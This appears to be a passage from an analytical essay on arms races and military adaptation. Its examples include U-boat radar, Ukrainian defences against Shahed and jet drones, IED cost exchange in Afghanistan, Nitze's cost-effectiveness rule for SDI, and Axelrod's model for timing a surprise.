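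Soviet officials described something similar after the Cold War, in interviews that John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull conducted for a Pentagon study completed in 1995. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes the study's conclusion that the Soviets did respond to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons had more to do with a defence industry that needed steady production. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, American analysts underestimated the industry's influence and so saw the build-up as more aggressive than it was.

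This suggests that reaction is easier to find in the design of weapons than in their number, so a planner should ask which part of the rival's arms program is supposed to respond. American restraint might have delayed a particular Soviet warhead or radar without slowing missile production.

Trachtenberg and colleagues go further and say they found no evidence that other powers reciprocated American restraint. They cite Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon and White House official, who points out that Russia did not do the same when the United States cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each. They argue openly against the action-reaction thesis, and they draw on interviews with former officials, some of whom helped make the policies that the thesis criticises.

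It also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. Miller calls it a false premise that the Russians react to the United States at all, yet the study says that American inaction often prompted adversaries to act. An adversary who builds because the other side has stopped is reacting, though in the opposite direction from the one McNamara feared. If the rival ignores us, restraint only saves money, but if he exploits it, we may lose the lead.

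### Statistical tests

Economists have tried to settle such questions by fitting versions of Richardson's equations to military budgets. A common test predicts a state's spending from its own past spending, then checks whether adding the rival's past spending improves the prediction.

An improvement doesn't prove that one state is reacting to the other. A regional war or a boom in export earnings can raise both budgets, one slightly before the other. Weapons take years to develop, so a response may come in a different year from the one tested. A state that responds to a forecast of its rival's spending may raise its own first. Soviet budgets were secret, so researchers had to use Western estimates. Total spending is also a crude measure, since it includes pensions and doesn't show a change from one kind of weapon to another.

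The results vary with the period and the method. The evidence of a reaction is probably strongest for India and Pakistan. Even there, the two coefficients are unlikely to be equal, because Pakistan has one dominant rival while India also arms with China in mind. Findings for Greece and Turkey have been inconsistent. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote a 1965 study by Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, who saw only a "vaguely discernible correlation" between changes in American and Soviet military spending. Some new programmes had provoked no reaction, and others had provoked imitation rather than a counter.

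Ernest May and three co-authors reached a similar view from the documents in an official Pentagon history completed in 1981. They found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected any sweeping generalisation about action-reaction cycles, Soviet designs or the momentum of technology.

### Russia, China and American missile defence

The current argument over missile defence has the same problems. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which had limited both superpowers' defences since 1972, and it later installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. On 1 March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons to the Russian parliament and described them as an answer to the American system.

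Putin had an obvious reason to blame Washington for weapons he might have wanted anyway, so the designs are better evidence than his speech of whether Russia was reacting to American missile defence. They include a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly around the interceptors and a nuclear-armed torpedo that would pass beneath them. Both are asymmetric responses, and it is hard to see why Russia would accept the expense and danger of developing them without some worry about missile defence. Sarmat, a heavy missile in the same set, is more ambiguous because it replaces an ageing Soviet model that Russia would have had to retire in any case.

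China's motives are harder to separate. In 2021 American researchers studying satellite pictures found more than 200 new missile silos under construction in China's western deserts. Chinese officials have long objected to American missile defences, and a larger force would help overwhelm them. But a government that feared losing a small missile force to a first strike would also want more silos, even if the United States had no interceptors.

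In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, since named Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in space. Russia and China condemned the plan in a joint statement that May. The plan cannot have caused the weapons of 2018 or the silos of 2021. But the history of MIRVs suggests that either government might respond well before the shield exists. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so any later increase in the number of Russian warheads could result from the treaty's end, from Golden Dome, or from something else. New work on something useful mainly against Golden Dome, such as a weapon for destroying interceptors in orbit, would be better evidence of a reaction to it.

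## Estimating how quickly each side adapts

A planner who expects a rival to react also needs to estimate how long the reaction will take. This depends partly on how good the rival's engineers are, but also on how fast the whole organisation learns, because a countermeasure cuts losses only when ordinary units have it and know how to use it. The military historian Williamson Murray (2009) argues in *Military Adaptation in War* that armed forces find this learning especially hard because they need drill and obedience to hold together under fire, while adaptation depends on subordinates who will question what their superiors believe.

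### From the first losses to general use

Adapting has six stages, which overlap in practice. A force has to notice a change, diagnose its cause, design a response, produce enough of it, train people to use it, and spread it to units that haven't met the problem yet. It can lose months at one stage even if it is quick at the other five.

Noticing is hard because commanders interpret losses in light of what they expected. Murray finds that nearly every armed force, even the most competent, goes to war with a mistaken picture of the fighting. Most try to make the war fit that picture and change only after heavy losses. He and Barry Watts had earlier suggested that forces that are careless with evidence in peacetime stay careless in wartime. Their example was the Royal Air Force, which in the first years of the Second World War did not address its bomber crews' inability to find their targets,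 let alone hit them.

A force may know it is losing aircraft or ships and still blame the wrong cause, as the German navy did when it lost U-boats in 1943.

Design stalls partly because peacetime tests don't closely resemble combat, and partly because some problems are hard. In early July 2026 Ukraine's military invited manufacturers to test interceptor drones built to catch Russia's new jet-powered attack drones. According to Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*, many of the interceptors were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometres per hour, and some crashed into fields and forests. Production was also holding Ukraine back. That same month Intelligence Online's *Ukraine air defences struggle against Russia's jet-powered drones* (2026) attributed the widening gap in the country's defences to a shortage of Giraffe radars and the lack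 of a mass-produced fast interceptor.

Software can shorten the training stage by giving new crews less to learn. By early June 2026, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026), Ukraine had automated about 95 per cent of the process of intercepting a propeller-driven drone. The operator chooses the target and authorises the attack, and the interceptor calculates the path and steers itself.

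The last stage, spreading, is easy to overlook because one unit's solution can be mistaken for the whole force's. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Adapt, Innovate, and Adapt Some More* calls passing lessons directly to neighbouring and follow-on units "horizontal dissemination". *Adaptation War* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, recommends that senior leaders say openly how much risk they will tolerate and give people the authority to make local changes, while keeping those local efforts linked. In *Adaptation under Fire* (2020), David Barno and Nora Bensahel look for adaptability in a force's doctrine, technology and leadership. A force with inventive junior officers can still adapt slowly if its manuals or purchasing rules hold them up.

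Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer, thinks planners should worry less about predicting surprises and more about recovering from them. His book *On Flexibility* (Finkel, 2011) argues that relying on intelligence to foresee the enemy's weapons and methods generally fails. A review of the book, also titled *On Flexibility* (Marcus, 2014), explains that Finkel grades recoveries from best to worst: full recovery followed by a new challenge to the enemy, neutralising the damage, reducing it, and failing to reduce it.

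Finkel compares four successful recoveries with three failures. In 1973 Egyptian antitank weapons surprised Israeli armoured units in Sinai, and commanders in the field changed their tactics fairly quickly, even though they had few other kinds of weapon. Soviet forces in Afghanistan did much worse, because rigid doctrine and a strict hierarchy left soldiers little room to try anything different.

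Seven cases with known outcomes are not enough to estimate how often flexibility works, but they do show that a side can recover from a surprise and still lose the war. Two of Finkel's successes are German recoveries, from the Soviet T-34 tank and from Window, the British radar decoy, in a war Germany lost.

### Radar and the U-boats, 1942–43

The contest between British aircraft and German submarines in the Bay of Biscay provides dates for two rounds of measure and countermeasure. U-boats crossed the bay between their French bases and the Atlantic, and they could travel on the surface at night because aircraft couldn't see them. In June 1942 British aircraft began to combine radar with a powerful searchlight, the Leigh Light. The radar led the crew to the submarine, and the light let them see it for the last part of the attack.

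From August the German navy fitted its boats with Metox, a receiver that picked up the radar's signals in time for a boat to dive. By autumn the night attacks had lost much of their effect. The German response took three or four months.

In March 1943 the British brought in a radar with a wavelength of ten centimetres, far too short for Metox to detect. The Germans had a good chance to work this out, since a month earlier they had recovered a ten-centimetre radar from a British bomber that came down near Rotterdam. But the navy came to suspect that signals from Metox itself were leading aircraft to the boats, and in August it ordered crews to stop using the receiver. That suspicion was wrong, unlike the similar warning about Monica that Bomber Command had rejected.

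Naxos, a receiver for the shorter wavelength, began to reach the boats only in the autumn, about seven months after the British started using the new radar. The second response took about twice as long as the first, and the Germans lost at least part of the extra time to the wrong diagnosis. It also came too late for the main battle. The Germans lost 41 U-boats in May 1943, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic convoy routes on 24 May. Radar was only one reason for those losses, alongside codebreaking, stronger escorts and longer-range aircraft.

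### The six-week figure

Accounts of the war in Ukraine often give a much shorter response time. The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026) reports that the opposing side takes an average of six weeks to develop a countermeasure to new technology, and attributes the figure to a French parliamentary committee. The committee's report, *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, by the senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), attributes it to the French Armed Forces Staff. General Marc Le Bouil, the head of French air defence, had given deputies the same figure in November 2025, eight months before the senators reported (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 17*, 2025). The figure therefore seems to have a single origin, the French military.

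The six-week figure has also become more exact with repetition. Le Bouil said "of the order of" six weeks, and so did the senators in the body of their report. Their summary, *La guerre des drones*, gave six weeks as the average, without that qualification. The longer version of the claim also covers two different things, the time an innovation takes to spread and the time the enemy takes to devise a countermeasure. None of these passages lists the innovations on which the figure is based. A side that has developed a countermeasure may still need months to bring it into general use, so six weeks probably understates response time as defined here.

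Other estimates differ mainly because they measure the time between one side's own changes, not how long the enemy takes to respond to each one. According to Theatrum Belli's *Guerre électronique*, electronic warfare software in Ukraine changes every one or two months and hardware about every six. Theatrum Belli's *Drones, épine dorsale des guerres contemporaines* describes a European Parliament report that puts Ukraine's innovation cycles at three to six months.

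For a forecast, it is more useful to ask what the adversary would need in order to respond. A change of tactics may require only an order. At Sedan in May 1940, the German general Heinz Guderian first kept his tanks concentrated and apart from his infantry, but within three days he was using the two together. Janis Kazocins, a former Latvian national security adviser, told the Canadian Press that Ukraine had learned to detect Russian drones by sound and shoot them down with heavy machine guns. The Russians responded by flying the drones 400 metres higher, out of the guns' range. Other responses need new parts. Le Bouil cited drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid radio jamming, and Shaheds with rear-facing cameras to spot pursuing interceptors. A new class of weapon also needs factories and trained crews, so six weeks is a poor guide to how long it will take.

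### Shaheds and interceptors

Russia began launching the Shahed, a cheap propeller-driven attack drone of Iranian design, at Ukraine in 2022. The big increase came later, from around 400 drones a month in 2024 to nearly 7,500 in May 2026, according to a researcher quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026).

Ukraine at first relied on missiles, guns and jamming to stop Shahed drones. In April 2024 Brave1, a state body that supports defence technology, opened a competition for small drones that could intercept other drones flying at up to 150 kilometres per hour. Dozens of companies and volunteer groups responded, and their interceptors cost far less than the missiles they replaced. Reuters puts the interception rate for propeller drones at around 90 per cent. The Kyiv Independent reports a peak of around 95 per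 cent, reached about two years after the competition opened and nearly four years after the first Shahed attacks.

Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered drones. The interceptors had depended on the low speed of the Shahed, which typically flies at less than 200 kilometres per hour. According to Ukrainian military data seen by Reuters, Russia launched about 450 drones with speeds between 240 and 500 kilometres per hour in June 2026, and about 2,850 in August. The existing interceptors could not keep up. Defence24 estimated that they were stopping only about 10 per cent of the jet drones, or roughly 300. Ukraine relied heavily on fighter aircraft, whose pilots were running short of missiles and sometimes had to use cannon, at the risk of flying into debris. In September Maksym Zhorin, deputy commander of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, complained publicly that Ukraine had lost the initiative.

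The interception rates for the following months suggest a quick recovery, but they don't all measure the same thing. At the end of September, NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reported a rate of 84 per cent for a single daytime raid. A month later the General Staff gave a rate of nearly 60 per cent over three months, but Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* notes that this covered only the Geran-4 and left out the faster Geran-5. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 66 per cent for jet-powered Shaheds in general in October.

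Rates for all drones together are less useful. Some include unarmed decoys, and the combined rate falls whenever Russia sends a larger share of jets, even if the defence does as well as before against each type. For 22–28 November, UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives 83 per cent overall, 77.4 per cent for jets and 91 per cent for all other drones.

The table below therefore covers only jet-powered drones. The figures for early November come from Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs*. The figures for two nights in December come from UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 77 drones, most of them jet-powered* (2026) and *Russia attacked Ukraine with 71 drones* (2026).

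| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Stopped | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | not given | not given | 66% | UA.News |
| 1–10 November | 1,695 | 1,406 | 83% | Interfax-Ukraine |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 871 | 77.4% | UA.News |
| Night of 1–2 December | 52 | 34 | 65% | UNN |
| Night of 3–4 December | 51 | 39 | 76% | UNN |

The defence clearly improved after October, but not steadily. The two nights are weak evidence of the trend. Each involved about fifty drones, so a single drone moves the rate by two points, and up to ten drones of all types were still in the air when the Air Force published its counts. All the figures come from Ukraine's armed forces, which want to reassure the public and need allies to send more missiles.

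In June, Russia was launching jet-powered drones by the hundred, and it took Ukraine about five months from then to start stopping roughly four in five of them. By early December it had still not matched its record against propeller drones. Most of the improvement seems to have come from weapons Ukraine already had. In October the General Staff credited fighters such as F-16s and MiG-29s with a significant role, and said that some of the new interceptors under test had shot down dozens of jet drones. Ukrainian crews had also brought down some by attacking head-on, which lets a slower interceptor hit a faster target. Meanwhile, Russia was fitting its drones with sensors that detect an approaching object and make the drone speed up.

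The number of drones getting through can also grow while the percentage shot down recovers. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counted 255 jets that the defence failed to stop in the last full week of November, compared with roughly 70 other drones. That is about 36 jets a day getting through, when in June Russia had been launching only about 15 a day.

### How often a side must renew its advantage

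Suppose one side fields a new measure every 12 weeks and the opponent takes 6 weeks to counter each one. The first side has an unanswered advantage for 6 weeks in every 12, or half the time. If T is the interval between new measures and R is the opponent's response time, the share of time with an unanswered advantage is R/T, up to a maximum of 1.

If the opponent cuts the response time to 3 weeks, the share falls to a quarter. To get back to half, the first side would have to introduce something new every 6 weeks, which would take twice as many designs, production runs and training courses. It can also get back to half by making its measures harder to diagnose or copy, if this doubles the opponent's response time, because doubling R has the same effect as halving T.

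The British introduced new measures in the Bay of Biscay in June 1942 and March 1943, nine months apart. The Germans took three or four months to counter the first, so the British had an unanswered advantage for between a third and just under half of the nine months.

The model leaves out differences in the size of advantages and any value a measure keeps after the opponent has answered it. Propeller drones, for example, still have some value to Russia although Ukraine stops about nine in ten, because Ukraine has to keep crews and interceptors ready for them. The model also uses one response time for every measure. If an opponent answers nine measures in 4 weeks each and a tenth in 24, the average is 6 weeks. A planner who relied on that average would overestimate how long the nine would last and might abandon the tenth while it was still worth exploiting.

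Russia may already be renewing its advantage before Ukraine has fully countered the Geran-4. On 2 December it launched 35 jet drones during the day, nearly all at Kyiv. Interfax-Ukraine's *Enemy launches 35 rocket-powered UAVs throughout day, mainly targeting Kyiv* quotes the Air Force as saying that most looked like the Geran-5, which flies much like a cruise missile. Visual identification can be wrong, and one day's attack doesn't show that Russia has changed its fleet. But if the Geran-5 becomes the standard model, Ukraine's interception rates against the Geran-4 will be a poor guide to the coming months.

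### Speed and mass

Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former prime minister of Ukraine, argues in *Winning Time* (2026) that the speed at which each side adapts is the decisive dimension of the war. He would judge any military decision by how much time it gains before the enemy can counter it. Clark, Crone and Patt similarly argue in *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report, that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with better firepower and equipment.

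Honcharuk points to the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate branch for drones, which has about 2.5 per cent of the country's military personnel and accounted for roughly a third of Russian losses over the past year. He advised the branch's first commander and helped create one of its brigades, so he knows it well but isn't neutral. The figures show that drone units do a great deal of damage for their size, but not how much of that damage results from fast adaptation, since a unit with plenty of drones might be deadly even if it was slow to modify them.

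He also concedes that a slower side "can still pay in mass, as Russia does." In his account, greater mass lets a side sustain losses for longer, while faster adaptation gets it better results from each exchange. This considerably weakens the word "decisive," because the faster side wins only if the slower side runs out of people, equipment or willingness first.

The jet drones complicate his argument further, because here Russia changed first and got more from each drone as a result. In May it launched nearly 7,500 drones, and if Ukraine stopped 90 to 95 per cent of them, about 375 to 750 got past the defence. In October Russia launched 6,473, and 1,614 got past. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because October's leaves out decoys and May's may not, but the difference is large.

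Russia could do so on that scale because its factory at Yelabuga was already making thousands of propeller drones a month. Russia redirected resources from those drones to the jets. Large factories shorten the production stage, so a side can be slow to invent something and still quick to put it into general use. In September, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that more than 60 Ukrainian companies were working on ways to stop the jets, but only a handful had shown results. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia was already building about 3,000 jets a month.

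## Comparing the cost of an advantage with the cost of the answer

A side that adapts quickly still has to pay for each answer, and its money or missiles may run out before the opponent's do. The *cost exchange* is the ratio of what one side spends on a measure to what the other spends to defeat it. If a $1,000 weapon costs $10,000 to stop, the cost exchange is 1 to 10.

The cost ratio between defender and attacker depends on the price of a unit on each side and the number of units the defender uses for each attacking unit it stops. A $5,000 shell that hits one time in four costs $20,000 per kill. Whether the ratio matters depends on the value of what the defender is protecting and on each side's budget. Many published comparisons give only the two unit prices.

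### Bombs in Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan is unusually well documented because American and Afghan forces logged the bombs they encountered. Trebbi and colleagues obtained records of 94,679 events involving improvised explosive devices (IEDs) from 2006 to 2014. The bomb exploded in 36,681 of them, about 39 per cent. Troops cleared another 43,420 bombs and found 14,578 stores of weapons and bomb materials.

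The bombs cost between five and several hundred dollars each. The United States spent roughly $4 billion a year on research into defeating them, and from 2007 it allocated a further $50 billion to blast-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan together. By 2014 Coalition troops had much better armour and detection equipment than they had started with.

Yet the bombs were about as effective in 2014 as in 2006. One of the study's statistical models implies that if 37 per cent of bombs exploded in 2006, about 40 per cent did in 2014. If 30 per cent of the explosions that hit Coalition forces killed or wounded somebody in 2006, the figure for 2014 would be 32.5 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

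The insurgents' answers were cheap, including the trigger that got round the $2.3 billion jammer. When the Coalition handed out many metal detectors, the insurgents changed their bomb materials, and in 2010 the Coalition brought in radar to find the new bombs. Many changes cost nothing because the insurgents only altered where or how they placed a bomb.

When Trebbi and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2020, they added a model of the contest in which each side divides a fixed budget between two periods. The *Appendix for Insurgent Learning* gives the insurgents' effectiveness in the second period as their share of the combined budget, Y_A/(Y_A + Y_G), where Y_A is the insurgents' budget and Y_G the government's. If a dollar bought as much for either side, insurgents with 1 per cent of the money would succeed 1 per cent of the time. The Afghan insurgents had far less money than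 the United States, but 39 per cent of the bombs exploded, so a dollar evidently bought much more for the insurgents.

### What the money may have prevented

The flat casualty rate doesn't by itself show whether the equipment helped, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same troops without it.

The nearest substitute is the Afghan police and Afghan army units without Coalition advisers. They generally didn't receive the new technology, and Afghan government forces mostly travelled in ordinary pickup trucks. Their losses rose. A model in the *Appendix for Insurgent Learning* implies that the share of explosions causing casualties rose by about 26 percentage points over the period for Afghan forces as a whole, and by less than one point for the Coalition.

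Some of that increase may have occurred because unsupported army units encountered more of the bombs as the Coalition withdrew. Explosions caused casualties about 75 per cent of the time in those units and closer to 50 per cent in units with Coalition advisers. But the trend also appears when Trebbi and colleagues analyse the police and the unsupported units separately. The true rise may have been steeper, because Afghan commanders had a reason to under-report casualties while the Coalition was deciding which districts to hand over to them.

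This makes it more likely that the spending protected Coalition troops, but doesn't prove it. Afghan police had different work and training from American soldiers, and they couldn't leave. Insurgents may also have put more effort into attacking them because Coalition vehicles had become harder to destroy.

In the 2018 version of the study, Trebbi and colleagues estimated the benefit in dollars, though they call the figures conjectures. They assumed that without the spending, Coalition casualty rates would have risen as fast as those of the Afghan police, which would have meant 849 more attacks that killed or wounded someone. They valued each casualty at $10 million, a figure economists use for a soldier's life, and compared the total with spending of at least $80 billion. The benefit is $8.5 billion, or a little over 10 per cent of the cost, if each attack caused one casualty, and about 15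 per cent if the average was one and a half.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It counts each wounded soldier as a death, which makes the return look better than it was. But it leaves out the patrols that commanders could send only because they had the vehicles. The $80 billion figure is also close to the combined cost of eight years of research and the entire vehicle programme, which also supplied Iraq. If the figure includes Iraq's share, the return in Afghanistan was higher than estimated.

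### Whether Iraq was a success

In *How the IED Won*, Shell (2017) reports that it took five attacks to cause one American casualty early in the Iraq war and twenty later on, after better armour and jammers arrived. In Afghanistan, by contrast, he finds that the number of attacks per casualty fell from 14 to 11 through 2010.

Jason Shell, a US Navy bomb-disposal officer who served in both wars, accepts that the equipment saved lives but does not call the result a success. A $265 bomb could disable a $525,000 vehicle, a ratio of about 1 to 2,000. Even if the insurgents had needed twenty such bombs for each vehicle, they would have spent $5,300, or about $1 for every $99 of the vehicle's cost. The American agency in charge aimed to make IEDs so costly and risky that insurgents would give them up, but the insurgents never did. During the wars, the bombs became cheaper while the equipment used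 against them became more expensive.

He attributes the fall in attacks in Iraq mainly to the increase in American troops and to Sunni tribesmen turning against the insurgency. The fall began in June 2007, six months into the troop increase and in the same month that the tribesmen began turning in large numbers. In Afghanistan, Coalition casualties fell after Afghan forces took the lead in 2012, but attacks on Afghan forces rose by 124 per cent that year, as much of the danger moved to them.

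Shell is right that the agency missed its own goal, but the vehicle's price is a poor measure of whether the money was well spent, because the army bought the vehicle to protect the people inside it. In *Ghosts of the Road* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Andrew Tenbusch and Trevor Phillips-Levine, two more naval officers, put the cost ratio at 1,000 to 1 and call the campaign a cost trap. They also think training may have done more than any device to reduce casualties, and a comparison of bombs with vehicles leaves training out.

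The sources also disagree about the facts. Shell reports that in both wars the share of bombs that troops found and cleared rose from 40 per cent in the earliest months to 60 per cent by the end of 2011, whereas Trebbi and colleagues found no improvement in Afghanistan. Both could be right if most of the Afghan gain came before 2006, when the records used by Trebbi and colleagues begin.

### Nitze's rule

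The IED figures describe a contest after it happened, but Paul Nitze used the cost exchange to decide in advance whether a defence was worth building. Nitze was an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, who had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles. In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, Nitze set three tests for any system the programme produced. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, the system had to be effective, able to survive an attack on itself, and cost-effective "at the margins".

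The third test compares the cost of the next unit on each side. Suppose that one more Soviet warhead costs $5 million and the extra defence needed to stop it costs $3 million. The Soviets would spend more than the Americans if they tried to overwhelm the shield, so they might not try. If the two prices were reversed, American spending on defence would encourage the Soviets to build more warheads. Nitze's rule therefore also predicts whether a rival will react, but only if the rival counts costs in the same way. Reagan made the rule official that May in a directive, the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985).

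Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger objected to the test, according to a White House briefing note of January 1987, *Memorandum From William Tobey and Steven Steiner*. His objection was that the first stage of any system carries fixed costs, such as tracking satellites, which make each early interceptor look expensive. The Pentagon's plan at the time called for 210 satellites with ten interceptors each and up to 1,000 more interceptors on the ground, for $32 billion to $60 billion. Dividing by 3,100 interceptors gives between $10 million and $19 million apiece. The test uses the cost of adding one more interceptor, which might have been far lower.

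Tobey and Steiner thought Weinberger had a limited but legitimate point. They still wanted to keep the rule, because dropping it would expose SDI to the charge that it encouraged the Soviets to build more missiles. The compromise kept the rule but deleted specific cost comparisons from the policy guidance. Some of SDI's supporters believed Nitze had meant to kill the programme all along. William Burns, a general who had served under him in arms talks, said the aim was to stop a premature deployment of something nobody knew would work.

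The opponent chooses the answer, which makes the costs harder to compare. Instead of adding warheads, the Soviets could have shot at the satellites, which Tobey and Steiner feared would open a hole in the defence. Even if stopping each additional warhead costs less than building it, the opponent may be able to defeat the defence more cheaply with an asymmetric response. A Soviet source claimed in 1985 that countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 per cent as much as the system. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* replied that they would cost more, and probably work less well, than SDI's critics alleged. The United States never built the system, so neither claim was tested.

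### Pricing a drone and its interceptor

Cheap attack drones have made the same calculation urgent. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran launched thousands of Shahed-136 drones at targets across the region, and the defenders shot down many with missiles designed for much more expensive targets.

The usual price for a Shahed is $20,000 to $50,000, the range that Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security gave in The News. A Patriot interceptor can cost more than $3 million. According to the Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*, American protocol is to fire at least two missiles. Taking the middle of the range for the drone, the sum is:

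Attacker: 1 drone × $35,000 = $35,000

Defender: 2 missiles × $3,000,000 = $6,000,000

Cost exchange: 35,000 to 6,000,000, or about 1 to 171

This assumes that the pair always hits, and it leaves out crews, radars and launchers.

The Iranian drone's price is the least well supported number in the comparison. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) notes that most estimates come from the Russian version and that none seems to be based on a breakdown of an Iranian drone's parts. An American copy with better electronics costs $35,000. A basic tractor costs about five times as much to make in the United States as in Iran, and dividing the copy's price by five gives the article's estimate of $7,000. One tractor is weak evidence for the price of a weapon, but Iran's costs are very likely lower than American ones.

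Ukraine's interceptor drones lower the defender's costs. The Merops costs under $20,000, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The makers of the Sting told Fox News that they can produce one for as little as $1,400 and that it is 90 per cent effective. If that means nine kills in ten launches, each kill costs about $1,560. The table shows what the defender spends for each dollar the attacker spends, at three prices for the attacker's drone. The Merops figures are based on a price of $20,000 and no misses.

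| Defender's answer | $7,000 drone | $35,000 drone | $50,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Patriot missiles | $857 | $171 | $120 |
| One Merops | $2.86 | $0.57 | $0.40 |
| Sting, at 90 per cent | $0.22 | $0.04 | $0.03 |

At any of these prices, a Patriot costs more than the drone it shoots down and a Sting costs less. Whether a Merops costs less depends on a figure that nobody outside Iran seems to know. All the prices date from the spring of 2026 or earlier and concern propeller drones, so they do not apply to the faster jet drones that Russia sent in large numbers that summer.

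Fixed costs matter too. War on the Rocks describes an American launcher that costs $2.85 million and fires $30,000 rockets. Against a $50,000 drone, it passes Nitze's test from the first shot because each rocket costs $20,000 less than its target. But the launcher has to shoot down 143 drones before the defender has spent no more than the attacker. If the drone costs $35,000, it has to shoot down 570. If the drone costs $7,000, the defender always spends more, because each rocket costs more than the drone it destroys.

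Defence is sometimes cheaper than attack. Ukrainian and Russian troops have hung old fishing nets over roads to stop $500 drones, much as the defenders at Stalingrad used chicken wire.

### When a poor ratio is worth paying

The cost ratio of 1 to 171 is the same whether the drone is heading for a radar or an empty field. Suppose the drone has a one in five chance of destroying equipment worth $100 million. The expected loss is $20 million, so spending $6 million to prevent it saves $14 million. If the most valuable thing the drone can hit is a $1 million warehouse, the defender should let it through or use a cheaper weapon against it.

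A rich defender can also afford a bad cost ratio for a long time. If it pays ten dollars for each of the attacker's and has fifty times the money, it will last five times as long. At 171 dollars to one, it would run out first. Tenbusch and Phillips-Levine reject the argument that a nation's wealth matters more than the ratio, because each dollar spent on interceptors is a dollar lost to something else. This does make a poor ratio costly, but a government may still prefer that cost to losing a refinery.

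A defender with enough money may still be unable to get enough missiles. Firing two Patriots at each of 10,000 drones would cost $60 billion, which the United States could afford, but it would take 20,000 missiles. Lockheed Martin delivered a record 620 of the PAC-3 type in 2025, and at that rate the order would take about 32 years. *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the entire American stock of Patriots at about 2,000, enough for 1,000 drones. Fortune (2026) reported that, by late April, CSIS estimated that the war had used up almost half of the PAC-3s and that restocking these and other depleted munitions would take one to four years.

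A scarce missile is worth more than its price. Ukraine relies on Patriots to stop Russian ballistic missiles, and European officials worried in March that American demand in the Middle East would slow deliveries to Ukraine. A defender who fires a Patriot at a drone spends $3 million and has one fewer Patriot to stop a ballistic missile, which may then get through and do damage.

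## Choosing when to use a surprise that may work only once

A secret advantage can stop working before it is used, unlike a Patriot missile, which will still work next month if left in its launcher. A side that has broken an enemy's code can lose the advantage by acting on what it reads, because the enemy may notice and change the code. It can also lose the advantage by waiting, because the enemy may change the code anyway. Whoever holds a surprise has to decide how important an occasion must be before risking it.

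In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Axelrod showed that cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons all raise the question of when to use a surprise that may work only once. He illustrated his answer with a dice game. His figures match a game in which each roll represents the current stakes, and the player either waits and pays the number rolled, in dollars, or acts and collects twice that number, which ends the game.

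Acting on the first roll, whatever it is, earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher earns an average of $9 but costs an average of 75 cents in passed-up rolls, leaving $8.25, the best possible average. Waiting for a six loses $3 on average, because the player wins $12 but first passes up an average of five lower rolls, at an average total cost of $15.

### Stealth and persistence

Waiting costs money in this game, but the secret never stops working while the player waits. In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev dropped that second assumption. They considered a government that knows of a flaw in a rival's computers, and described its secret with two probabilities. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that the secret will still work next year if the government uses it now. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the government holds it back.

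Each year the government learns the current stakes, s. It doesn't know what later stakes will be, only how likely each level is. It picks a threshold, T, and uses the secret whenever the stakes are at least that high. G(T) is the average gain on those occasions. A discount rate, w, makes later gains count for less, so with w = 0.9 a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. The value of the secret, V, is then:

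V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The first half covers the years when the stakes are high enough. The government collects the gain and keeps the secret with probability S. The second half covers the other years, when it gains nothing and keeps the secret with probability P. Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes, P is 0.8, S is 0.4 and w is 0.9. With a threshold of 3, the government uses the secret on four rolls out of six and gains an average of 4.5 each time it does, so the top of the fraction is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The bottom is (1 − 0.72) + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.52. The secret is therefore worth 3/0.52, or about 5.77. The table gives the value at every threshold for this secret and for a less durable one.

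| Use the secret on a roll of at least | P = 0.8, S = 0.4 | P = 0.3, S = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 | **4.05** |
| 2 | 5.75 | 3.96 |
| 3 | **5.77** | 3.66 |
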